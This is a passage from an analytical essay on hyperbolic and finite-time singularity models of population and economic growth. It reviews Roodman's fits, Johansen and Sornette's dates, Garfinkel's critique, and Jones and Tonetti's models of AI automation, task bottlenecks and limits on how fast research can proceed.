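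If this is right, someone fitting the curve in 1690 would have put the blow-up eleven centuries later than the 1960 estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. Birchenall gives an example of a prediction that would have been too early. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic period, when farming spread, would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

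The data after 1700 don't determine the date very precisely either. Yakovenko notes that by changing the exponent k slightly, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette obtained decent fits to data up to 2000 with blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* finds that even a date near 2100 fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 paper covered only the uncertainty within one formula, assuming the formula would continue to hold.

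For the years after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the straight line with a curve that bends away from zero:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Here C is a constant and τ = 32 years sets the width of the bend. Long before 2030 the curve is almost the same as the hyperbola, but it peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of reaching infinity. Yakovenko suggests that growth could not keep accelerating once its characteristic time had shrunk to about a human lifetime.

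The new curve describes the past three centuries well, but its forecast already looks doubtful. With about 8.3 billion people alive in late 2026, population has probably passed the predicted maximum, although the World Bank totals that Yakovenko used are slightly lower than the UN's. The curve is also symmetrical around 2030, so population would have to fall as fast as it rose, reaching 5.8 billion by 2062. That is an average decline of about 1.1% a year, faster than Japan's natural decrease today. The UN instead projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko replies that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. This is a fair defense of the broad pattern, but the UN's projected peak is more than five decades after 2030.

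### The missing variable

Birchenall considers the mathematics of the 1960 paper sound and says von Foerster was right to recognize faster-than-exponential growth. Ediev describes the fit as extraordinarily good from 1600 to about the middle of the 20th century. He thinks it may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, better technology improves survival, and population grows further. The long fit is some evidence for that feedback, but not evidence that the feedback would last.

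Birchenall thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. People could make the same mistake with today's falling birth rates. As a parody, Birchenall applies Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and calculates that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. (At that constant rate, nearly two million people would still be alive then, so the calculation must include some further assumption.) Birchenall extends the warning to forecasts about artificial intelligence, where rapid progress may be real and important but need not accelerate forever.

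The 1960 equation combines births and deaths into one growth rate that depends only on the number of people. Describing the demographic transition would take at least one more variable, such as the number of children per woman, and a rule for how it responds to income, education and child survival.

Some of the evidence for such a rule existed in 1960. Families in many rich countries had been getting smaller since the late 19th century, and even the postwar baby boom had not brought back the old family sizes. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals so that migration and local fluctuations would not distort the fit. The totals also hid that larger and richer populations were no longer growing faster in the countries that had industrialized first.

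## Singularity dates fitted to world output

World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but economic growth has slowed much less because output per person has kept rising. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Output may also suit the growth equation better than population does. If new ideas drive growth, then growth depends on how much invention a society can support, which is determined by its wealth as well as its population.

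### Why larger populations grew faster

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the pattern in the 1960 population equation. Kremer's model makes three assumptions:

- People live at subsistence level. If output per person rises, population grows until output per person is back where it started.
- Output depends on technology, A, and population, L, according to Y = (A·L)^(1−α). Land is limited, so α is above 0, and doubling the population less than doubles output.
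- A larger population contains more inventors, and new ideas build on old ones, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population: dA/dt = B·L·A.

Under the first two assumptions, better technology leads to more people. If α is 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology lets the world support 2% more people. Under the third, technology improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, as in the growth equation with ε = 1.

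Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to 1 million BCE. With data up to 1960, the estimated exponent was 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years provide separate evidence. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, and more slowly in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population.

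The subsistence assumption stopped being realistic once living standards began to rise, so a model of the past two centuries has to include output as well as population.

### From growth data to a date

One way to estimate a blow-up date is to fit a curve to output over time. An analyst picks a candidate date, t*, and plots the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the time left until t*. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight line with slope −1/ε, so the best candidate is the date with the straightest line. In practice, many dates give almost equally straight lines.

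Kremer instead compared growth rates with levels. This method estimates a and ε by relating the growth rate between each pair of successive observations to the level at the first. The time left is then about 1/(ε·g0), where g0 is the growth rate the fitted equation gives for today's level. Today's actual growth rate may be quite different.

### The common date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They used United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output by the economist Bradford DeLong, and several stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790.

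The fits to world output used only three preset dates, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the curve fitted satisfactorily with all of them, so the date of 2052 does not come from output. The curve was also fitted to the logarithm of output instead of output itself, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. That implies a different feedback from Kremer's, closer to the x·(log x)² equation. It also makes the result depend on the units, because switching from dollars to billions of dollars subtracts a constant from every logarithm and changes the shape of the curve.

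A plain hyperbola fitted to population gave a singularity date of 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, and the best fit moved to 2056. This curve has seven adjustable parameters, and they had at most 19 data points. To check the result, they repeated the fit with some points added or removed. With data up to 1970 the date was 2034, with data up to 1990 it was 2043, and with data up to late 1999 it was 2062. The predicted singularity was therefore 64 years away in 1970 and still 62 years away in late 1999, as one would expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

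One fit to the Dow Jones put the singularity in 2053, but another with almost the same error put it in 2046. On Johansen and Sornette's curve, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The actual index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

Johansen and Sornette interpret the 2052 singularity as an abrupt transition to a new regime, similar to a phase transition in physics. They argue that familiar kinds of invention cannot prevent it, because invention is part of the feedback that produces the singularity. The new regime might be a severe recession, a stable balance with nature or, if people settle other planets, a later round of accelerating growth.

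They knew that population growth had already been slowing for 30 years. By their dates, the growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity, which they considered close because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years in the data. They attributed the slowdown to friction and finite-size effects, meaning the limits of any real system. For example, a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In the ideal equations it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but in reality air resistance and contact with the table stop it.

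In terms of growth, 1970 is not close to a blow-up in 2052, because with ε = 1 population would have grown about fortyfold between 1970 and 2050. Johansen and Sornette also give no equation for the friction, so their account is compatible with growth slowing 8, 80 or 300 years before the date.

### Roodman's data

Roodman estimated world output by multiplying population by output per person. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each producing $400, an estimate of bare subsistence. By 2019, output had reached $73.6 trillion.

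For most of the 12,000 years, the output series is close to a rescaled population series, so it contains little separate information about output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption can get the direction of change wrong. Incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in the series, world output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

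Roodman's model adds random shocks to the growth equation with depreciation. Roodman chooses the parameters that make each observation most probable, given the one before it. The most ancient observations count about a third as much as modern ones because they are so uncertain. Roodman slightly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, after the development of language, and to use one observation per decade after 1950, because short-term fluctuations in yearly data could hide the long-term trend.

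With these choices, the exponent ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median blow-up year is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 2031 to 2063. The next table shows how the results change with other choices.

| Data | ε | Median blow-up year, starting from 2019 | Chance of never blowing up, starting from the first observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | about 1 in 6 billion |
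| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |

The last column varies so much because depreciation and bad luck matter a lot when output is tiny. Growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories starting in 1 million BCE. For paths starting from 2019 output, the chance of never blowing up is negligible in all four versions, and about 1 in 10^69 in the preferred one.

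That probability is conditional on the equation and its parameters holding forever, so it leaves out the most likely reason growth would not explode, which is that the feedback weakens. The 16-year range, like the margin of error in the 1960 population paper, does not account for errors in the form of the equation.

Mistakes in the ancient data hardly affect the date. When Roodman lowered all the figures by their estimated uncertainty, cutting the earliest by almost two-thirds, the median date moved only to 2050. Raising them by the same factors moved it to 2043. The choice of variable affects the date much more. The same model gives 2175 for population, 2028 for world output per person and 2065 for output per person in France, though it fits the two per-person series poorly.

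### Recent growth against the model

For each period, the table below compares average growth in Roodman's series with the growth rate that the preferred equation gives, without shocks, for a typical level of output.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.11% |
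| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.36% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1990 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 5.6% |

Unlike a constant growth rate, the equation captures a rise in growth rates of several hundredfold. But actual growth has departed from it for centuries at a time. In the first millennium, growth was far slower than the equation predicts, and after 1870 it was far faster. Since 1990 it has been slower again, and the gap is widening, because the equation predicts growth of about 7% a year at 2019's level of output.

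Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and simulating many paths up to that date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulated paths. If the model were right, highs and lows would come in random order, but a statistical test rejects random ordering (p = 0.007).

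The slowdown has also pushed the date back. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median blow-up year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. Johansen and Sornette's date had moved back in much the same way.

### Instability and collapse

Roodman sees the fit as evidence that the world economy is unstable and that output might "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". He does not read 2047 as a forecast. Models such as Solow's settle into steady growth only because output in them does not affect technology or labor. Once output can affect every input, the inputs almost always explode or decay.

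To show that an accelerating economy need not head for infinity, Roodman added natural resources, R, to a simulated economy with four other inputs:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

Resources renew by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output, Y. While output is less than a tenth of the resource stock, resources accumulate, which makes growth take off about a thousand years earlier than in the simulation with fixed resources. Output then passes the threshold and keeps accelerating, so resources soon run out. Since nothing can be produced without them, output falls to zero.

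A fixed stock of resources did not prevent the explosion in the earlier simulation. The collapse happens because production destroys resources at a rate that does not fall as they become scarce. In a real economy, scarcity would raise prices, and people would use less or find substitutes. Roodman acknowledges that the model leaves out such responses and hopes the scenario is unrealistic. The model still shows that the same accelerating growth can precede either an explosion or a collapse, so we can't infer which to expect from a good fit to history.

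### Hanson's exponential periods

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different account of the same history. In his model, world output over the past two million years is the sum of three exponential terms, for hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. All three were present from the start, but the faster ones were at first too small to notice.

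A simple example shows how this produces sudden jumps. Suppose a new sector of size 1, growing at 4% a year, appears in an economy of size 1,000 that otherwise grows at 0.1%. After 120 years the new sector is about a tenth of the total, and overall growth is 0.5%. A little over a century later it is nine-tenths of the total, and growth is 3.6%. Growth then levels off near 4% unless another, faster sector appears.

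A sum of three exponentials never becomes infinite. But Hanson expected another jump to faster growth, after which output would double within days or weeks, and he thought this quite possible within a century. Roodman points out that if such jumps continued, each to a much faster rate, the periods between them would become so short that the series would end in a singularity. Hanson extrapolated from only two jumps, which are very little evidence for the size or timing of a third.

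### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubts that the data show steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Population figures for most of the world are "guesstimates" even for the years 1500 to 1800. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

Using population data only up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated the exponent at between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with exponential growth until 1700. Its upper end is also close to Roodman's 0.55, so it does not rule out a feedback strong enough for a blow-up. Garfinkel puts little weight on the estimate because the data are so poor.

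In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth must have sped up well before 1700. The usual estimates imply about fivefold growth between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, the previous 10,000 years would have brought 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. But this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. As Christiano noted, if output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would imply about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, a much more plausible figure. Roodman's series shows 49-fold growth over those 10,000 years.

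Garfinkel finds it more natural to think of separate eras with different causes of growth. Farming societies grew by clearing land and improving crops and animals, and had almost no organized research. Some of the growth after 1500 came from a one-time event, the spread of potatoes and corn from the Americas. Christiano replied that a long list of differences between eras makes a sudden jump less likely, unless there is a reason for them all to change together.

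Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether ε equals 1, when any value above 0 leads to a blow-up. He also argued that both critics and supporters rarely specify how large and how independent a model's errors should be. Unless they do, any curve can be said to fit, because the error term absorbs any gap between the curve and the data.

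### Steady growth in rich countries

The most reliable data come from rich countries over the past century or two, and they show hardly any acceleration. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. These figures imply that total growth slowed from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year as the economy became much larger, whereas the feedback, if it operated within one country, would have made growth speed up.

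World output grew quickly after 1950 partly because poorer countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. This catch-up growth ends when a country reaches the technological frontier, as it did in Japan. If rich countries keep growing at their usual rate and population growth slows as expected, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less.

Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth at the frontier has been so steady. Charles Jones suggested that population growth is the ultimate source of this growth, but American population growth fell to a quarter of its old rate without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. Roodman therefore thinks, like Davidson, that steady growth could be temporary and that faster or slower growth could follow.

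### What each pattern implies for the future

If Roodman's equation holds from 2019 onward, output doubles by about 2028 on the median path and becomes infinite around 2047. If growth continues at its 1990–2019 average of 3.5%, output doubles by 2039. At 2.5%, it doubles by 2047. Data from the next few years can therefore distinguish the equation from steady growth, and the data since 1990 already fit steady growth better.

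The past data rule out a single exponential over the whole 12,000 years, which does far worse than accelerating growth in Roodman's statistical test. But the test did not include Hanson's sum of exponentials or Garfinkel's separate eras, and nobody in this debate has compared those two models and accelerating growth using the same data and the same treatment of errors. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the theory of a feedback between people and ideas, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to it.

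Under a rougher rule that Christiano would accept, each new doubling of output carries a real chance of another acceleration, because growth has often sped up within a few doublings. Several decades of slowing growth, however, make stagnation more likely than it once was. The rule gives no date, but it doesn't require choosing between a smooth curve and a series of jumps.

It is harder still to tell Hanson's account apart from permanently steady growth, because both imply roughly constant growth until the next jump begins. Even if a new sector doubles every year, it adds almost nothing to the total while it is a thousandth of the economy, so world output would be one of the last measures to show it.

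## Limits that weaken the feedback: essential tasks and harder research

Fits to past output use a constant feedback exponent ε. In models of research and production, ε depends on how hard new ideas are to find and how much of the work still needs people. If ideas get harder to find, or if a few essential tasks still need people, the feedback can weaken so much that a blow-up comes decades later or never.

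### Harder research

Suppose that machines do all the research and that their number grows in step with technology, A. Aghion and colleagues describe this case with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

As before, φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. This is the growth equation with ε = φ, so technology becomes infinite in finite time only if φ is above 0, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier to find. If φ is below 0, progress slows even though there are more machine researchers every year.

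The estimate that D is about 3 for the whole economy corresponds to φ = −2. If technology starts out improving by 3% a year, it takes 50 years to double, another 200 to double again and 800 more to double a third time. With φ = 0, it would double every 23 years. With φ = 0.5, it would become infinite after 67 years.

A blow-up can still happen when φ is negative, because the loop gain can exceed 1 if machines also do enough of the production. The lower φ is, the more of the production machines have to do.

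Economists have two main explanations for why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it, so as knowledge accumulates, they spend longer in training or specialize more narrowly. The other is "fishing out", which means that people find the easy ideas first and leave the harder ones.

Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might escape the burden of knowledge, because it could understand far more of what is already known than any person can. Fishing out would presumably affect AI and people alike, since a better fisherman, in their comparison, "would not change what is in the pond". Fishing out also applies to an AI system that improves itself, because the system has to find ideas for improvements and may find the easy ones first.

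The estimate of D comes from the record of human research, which reflects both problems. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the slowdown, D would be lower for AI researchers than for people. If fishing out explains all of it, a D of 3 would apply to AI too.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on growth models, suggests that AI could raise φ by making it easier to find and combine earlier work. The essay acknowledges that the evidence for this is still anecdotal. φ would rise only if the advantage kept growing as ideas accumulated, so a one-time improvement in searching would leave it unchanged.

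Fast research can also reduce the incentive to do research. Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that take two steps, where machines can do the first but the second needs people. A company pays for the human step because it expects to profit until a rival brings out something better. If machines complete the first step almost instantly, rivals catch up almost immediately and the profits disappear. Companies then stop paying for the second step, and innovation tapers off. This can happen only if some part of research continues to need people.

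### Perfecting some of the tasks

Production also stays finite if an essential task still requires people and they can do only a limited amount of it. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ = 1/2. Output, Y, then depends on two tasks in this way:

1/Y = a1/Y1 + a2/Y2

Y1 and Y2 are the amounts of each task, and a1 and a2 are constants that reflect their importance. The same arithmetic applies to someone who takes six hours to write a report and three hours to check it. If the writing took no time, each report would take three hours instead of nine, so the person could produce at most three times as many.

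For other values of σ, the equation becomes

Y^(−r) = a1·Y1^(−r) + a2·Y2^(−r), with r = (1−σ)/σ

If σ is below 1, r is positive. As Y1 goes to infinity, Y1^(−r) goes to zero, so the second term alone determines output, which stays finite as long as Y2 does.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the size of the gain from a single number, the share of total costs, s, that goes to the task that becomes perfect. In a competitive market, a firm pays for each task according to how much a little more of it would add to output. With this production function, a task's share of costs therefore equals its term's share of the right-hand side. Making the task infinitely productive removes that term, which leaves

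(new Y)^(−r) = (1−s)·(old Y)^(−r)

Raising both sides to the power −1/r gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If software became infinitely productive at everything it now does, output would rise by only 0.9% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then consider cognitive work. Labor receives about two-thirds of national income, and they suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer, so s = 1/3. Infinite productivity in all such work would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they report 18%).

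The table shows how many times larger output would become for other values of σ.

| σ | Software perfected (s = 2%) | Half of labor's work perfected (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Output stays finite for every σ below 1, but the gain from perfecting cognitive work ranges from modest to enormous.

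The formula also holds everything else constant, including the number of people in each remaining job. In practice, people who had done cognitive work would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by 48% instead of 19%. If the capital stock then grew in proportion to output, it would eventually bring output to 2.7 times its original level. The 18% figure is therefore closer to an immediate effect than to a long-run one.

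### Evidence for a low σ

Jones and Tonetti chose σ = 0.3 partly because of research on how easily firms replace labor with capital. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Gechert and colleagues favored an elasticity of 0.3, while two other studies, from 2021 and 2025, found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper bounds on σ because capital and labor are easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. When wages rise, firms can shift whole tasks from people to machines.

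Spending on computers provides separate evidence against a σ above 1. Computers' share of business income in the United States rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept increasing enormously. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have increased the share. The earlier rise is compatible with a low σ, because new uses for computers raise their share while falling prices reduce it.

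*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with an example. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

This evidence comes from a period when computers could do only a limited range of tasks. It shows that cheap computing did not replace the other tasks, but not how long those tasks will need people.

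### Measuring seventy years of automation

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines take over human tasks. Official statistics don't record this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at intervals of about a decade. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates, weighting every task equally.

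By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%.

Jones and Tonetti used these rates to work out how fast machines improve at the tasks they already do. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers have fewer left to do, so each gets more labor. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the human tasks has the same effect as making workers 1.7%/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4% more effective. Workers' measured effectiveness rose by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation accounts for all of that increase, so people hardly improved at any given task.

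Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor don't explain, still grew by 1.2% a year. Nearly all of this growth must have come from better machines. Since capital received only about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

These figures are minimums if machines tend to take over tasks that use more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti think they do, because machines are often good at things people find difficult, such as complicated mathematics, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking.

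They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, the economy would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth. Better machines would have added less and less, because the tasks people still did would have held back output.

The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The numbers have also changed between versions of the paper. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts the gap at 5 points. The 3.6 figure comes from the 29 March version, which Jones and Tonetti labeled preliminary. They published another version in November.

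### Two futures and three kinds of last task

Jones and Tonetti then put these measurements into a model of future growth. A fixed share of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money. Research also becomes harder over time, with φ = −2.

The simulations use two sets of numbers. In both, people improve by 0.5% a year. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people.

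Past data can't show whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions, with the following results.

| Assumption about the last tasks | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy is like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |
| People's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | growth slowly rises toward 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
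| Machines do every task by some date | infinite income | infinite income before 2060 |

In the first row, machines become able to do a practically unlimited amount of their own tasks, but total output can grow only as fast as people improve at theirs. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building.

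If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates very slowly. It reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth stayed at its initial 2%.

For the next 75 years, the growth paths under the three assumptions are indistinguishable, although one leads to infinite income and another to almost no growth. Even with perfect data on output, an economist in 2080 could not tell which path the economy was following. Evidence about the last tasks, such as whether machines were getting any better at them, might be more informative.

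The simulation of the computer-like economy reaches infinity just before 2060, but that date is not a forecast for the actual economy. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the real rate, and assumes that machines everywhere were already improving like computers by then.

### How close the first future is to a blow-up

In the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which is different from φ. It works like the loop gain, and the model blows up if Φ is above 1. They calculate Φ as 0.95 if AI continues the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer-like economy.

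When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a rate of

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1%, this is the 19% in the table. With Φ = 0.9 it would be 9%, and with Φ = 0.5 only 1%.

So the economy that grows by just 2.5% in 2075 is very close to the threshold for a blow-up. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for Φ that makes it easy to try other values:

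Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1. With σ = 0.4, the lowest estimate in the studies from 2021 and 2025, Φ rises to 1.1, which is enough for a blow-up. If x is instead half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ falls to about 0.6, and growth settles at just over 1% a year.

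These values are only rough, because a full recalculation would change other parameters too. But they show that slow growth over the next few decades is a much safer conclusion than no blow-up later.

### Why the explosion takes 40 years instead of 23

For the computer-like economy, Jones and Tonetti made a quick estimate of the blow-up date by treating the whole system as one quantity, X:

dX/dt = g·X^Φ

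This is the growth equation with ε = Φ − 1 = 1.06. With an initial growth rate of 4.2%, the formula t* = 1/(ε·g0) gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years, compared with about 40 years in the full simulation.

In the one-variable equation, the feedback has its full long-run strength from the start. But when the simulation begins, people still do about a fifth of the tasks, and the machines' progress adds little to output until that share shrinks much further. Jones and Tonetti also note that the full model has more than one changing quantity, so the equation can only be a rough approximation.

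After 20 years, before either model blows up, growth is about 38% a year in the one-variable equation and just under 10% in the simulation. If the simulation's growth were exactly hyperbolic, a rise from 4.2% to 9.6% in 20 years would imply an ε of about 0.67 and a blow-up after 36 years, much closer to the simulated date. The essential tasks therefore reduce the effective exponent for decades but don't prevent the infinity.

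### Automation that keeps speeding up

Davidson and colleagues, whose simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, also found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

This is partly because workers move into fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose machines are already perfect at everything they do, so only the human tasks limit output. Each time the share of tasks that people do halves, each remaining human task gets twice as much labor, and fewer tasks limit output. At σ = 0.3, each halving raises the limit on output by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7.

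If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks every year, the human share halves about every 41 years, and the limit rises by 2.4% a year. Aghion and colleagues show that automation at a constant rate like this can produce steady exponential growth without an explosion, even though machines end up doing almost everything.

Growth keeps accelerating only if automation keeps accelerating too. If each halving of the human share took half as long as the one before, infinitely many halvings would fit into 82 years. The limit on output would then rise to infinity by the end of that period, even though σ never changed.

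In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold back the whole economy, because those are the most profitable to automate.

*Data-Driven Automation* contains a related result about machines that learn from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, companies put more of their capital into the tasks for which they have little data, because those tasks hold back the others. The machines improve with the data they produce as they work, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are easy to substitute, capital can flow to tasks with plenty of data, and automation may stop at a small set of them. A low σ makes bottlenecks more severe, but it also leads companies to invest in removing them.

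Such investment works only if money or data can solve the problem. It may not help with tasks that customers want a person to do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give this as one reason why growth of 10% or more is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but only if automation is fast across the whole economy and people keep spending heavily on what machines make. If people spend their extra income on personal services or scarce physical goods instead, total growth slows however quickly the machines improve.

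Moll and Imas consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline, and point out that 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years. They have also bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of the essay on transistors and productivity, likewise expects weak links to slow the gains, but allows that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. (Jones has worked at Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 2026.)

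### When people are no longer the bottleneck

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's fastest case is too slow. It responds to a later version of their paper, which has σ = 0.2 and growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest case. That is faster than the 10% in the March version, despite the lower σ, so other assumptions must have changed too.

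Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower case puts it in the 2040s or later. The paper's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks. Bayesian Investor cites the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but those are mostly computer tasks, and applying the trend to nursing or electrical work is a further assumption.

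The essay on economists and AI optimists proposes adding digital workers to the model as labor that companies can increase by investing. This would remove the main obstacle to growth, which is that human labor increases slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, adding digital workers would have much the same effect as automating the remaining tasks sooner, so the proposal is another way of disputing the pace of automation.

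Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is largely right for growth by replication. If machines can do every task, even badly, a company can put more of them on the tasks they do slowly. Doubling the number of machines at every task doubles output, whatever σ is, and the economy can keep growing exponentially without any more people.

A growth model usually needs more than replication to reach infinity. Suppose machines become infinitely fast at every task except one, at which they never improve. Nearly all machines then work on the slow task, and output grows only in proportion to the number of machines. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, whose speed has increased by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is limited by natural laws. If σ is below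 1 and electricity remains essential, power plants matter more for long-run growth than computers.

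## Limits on speed: work that must be done in sequence

Even if machines could do every task, each round of improvement would still take time. Researchers have to train a new AI model before it can help design the next one, and a company has to build a chip factory before it can sell the chips. A blow-up requires infinitely many rounds of feedback in a finite time, which is impossible if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however short.

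### Growth in steps

Ord compares the feedback in AI research to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The speaker plays a sound, the microphone picks it up, and the speaker plays it again, louder. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but a round of feedback in AI research can last months or years.

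With ε = 1, growth in steps follows the equation

x(n+1) = x(n) + a·x(n)²

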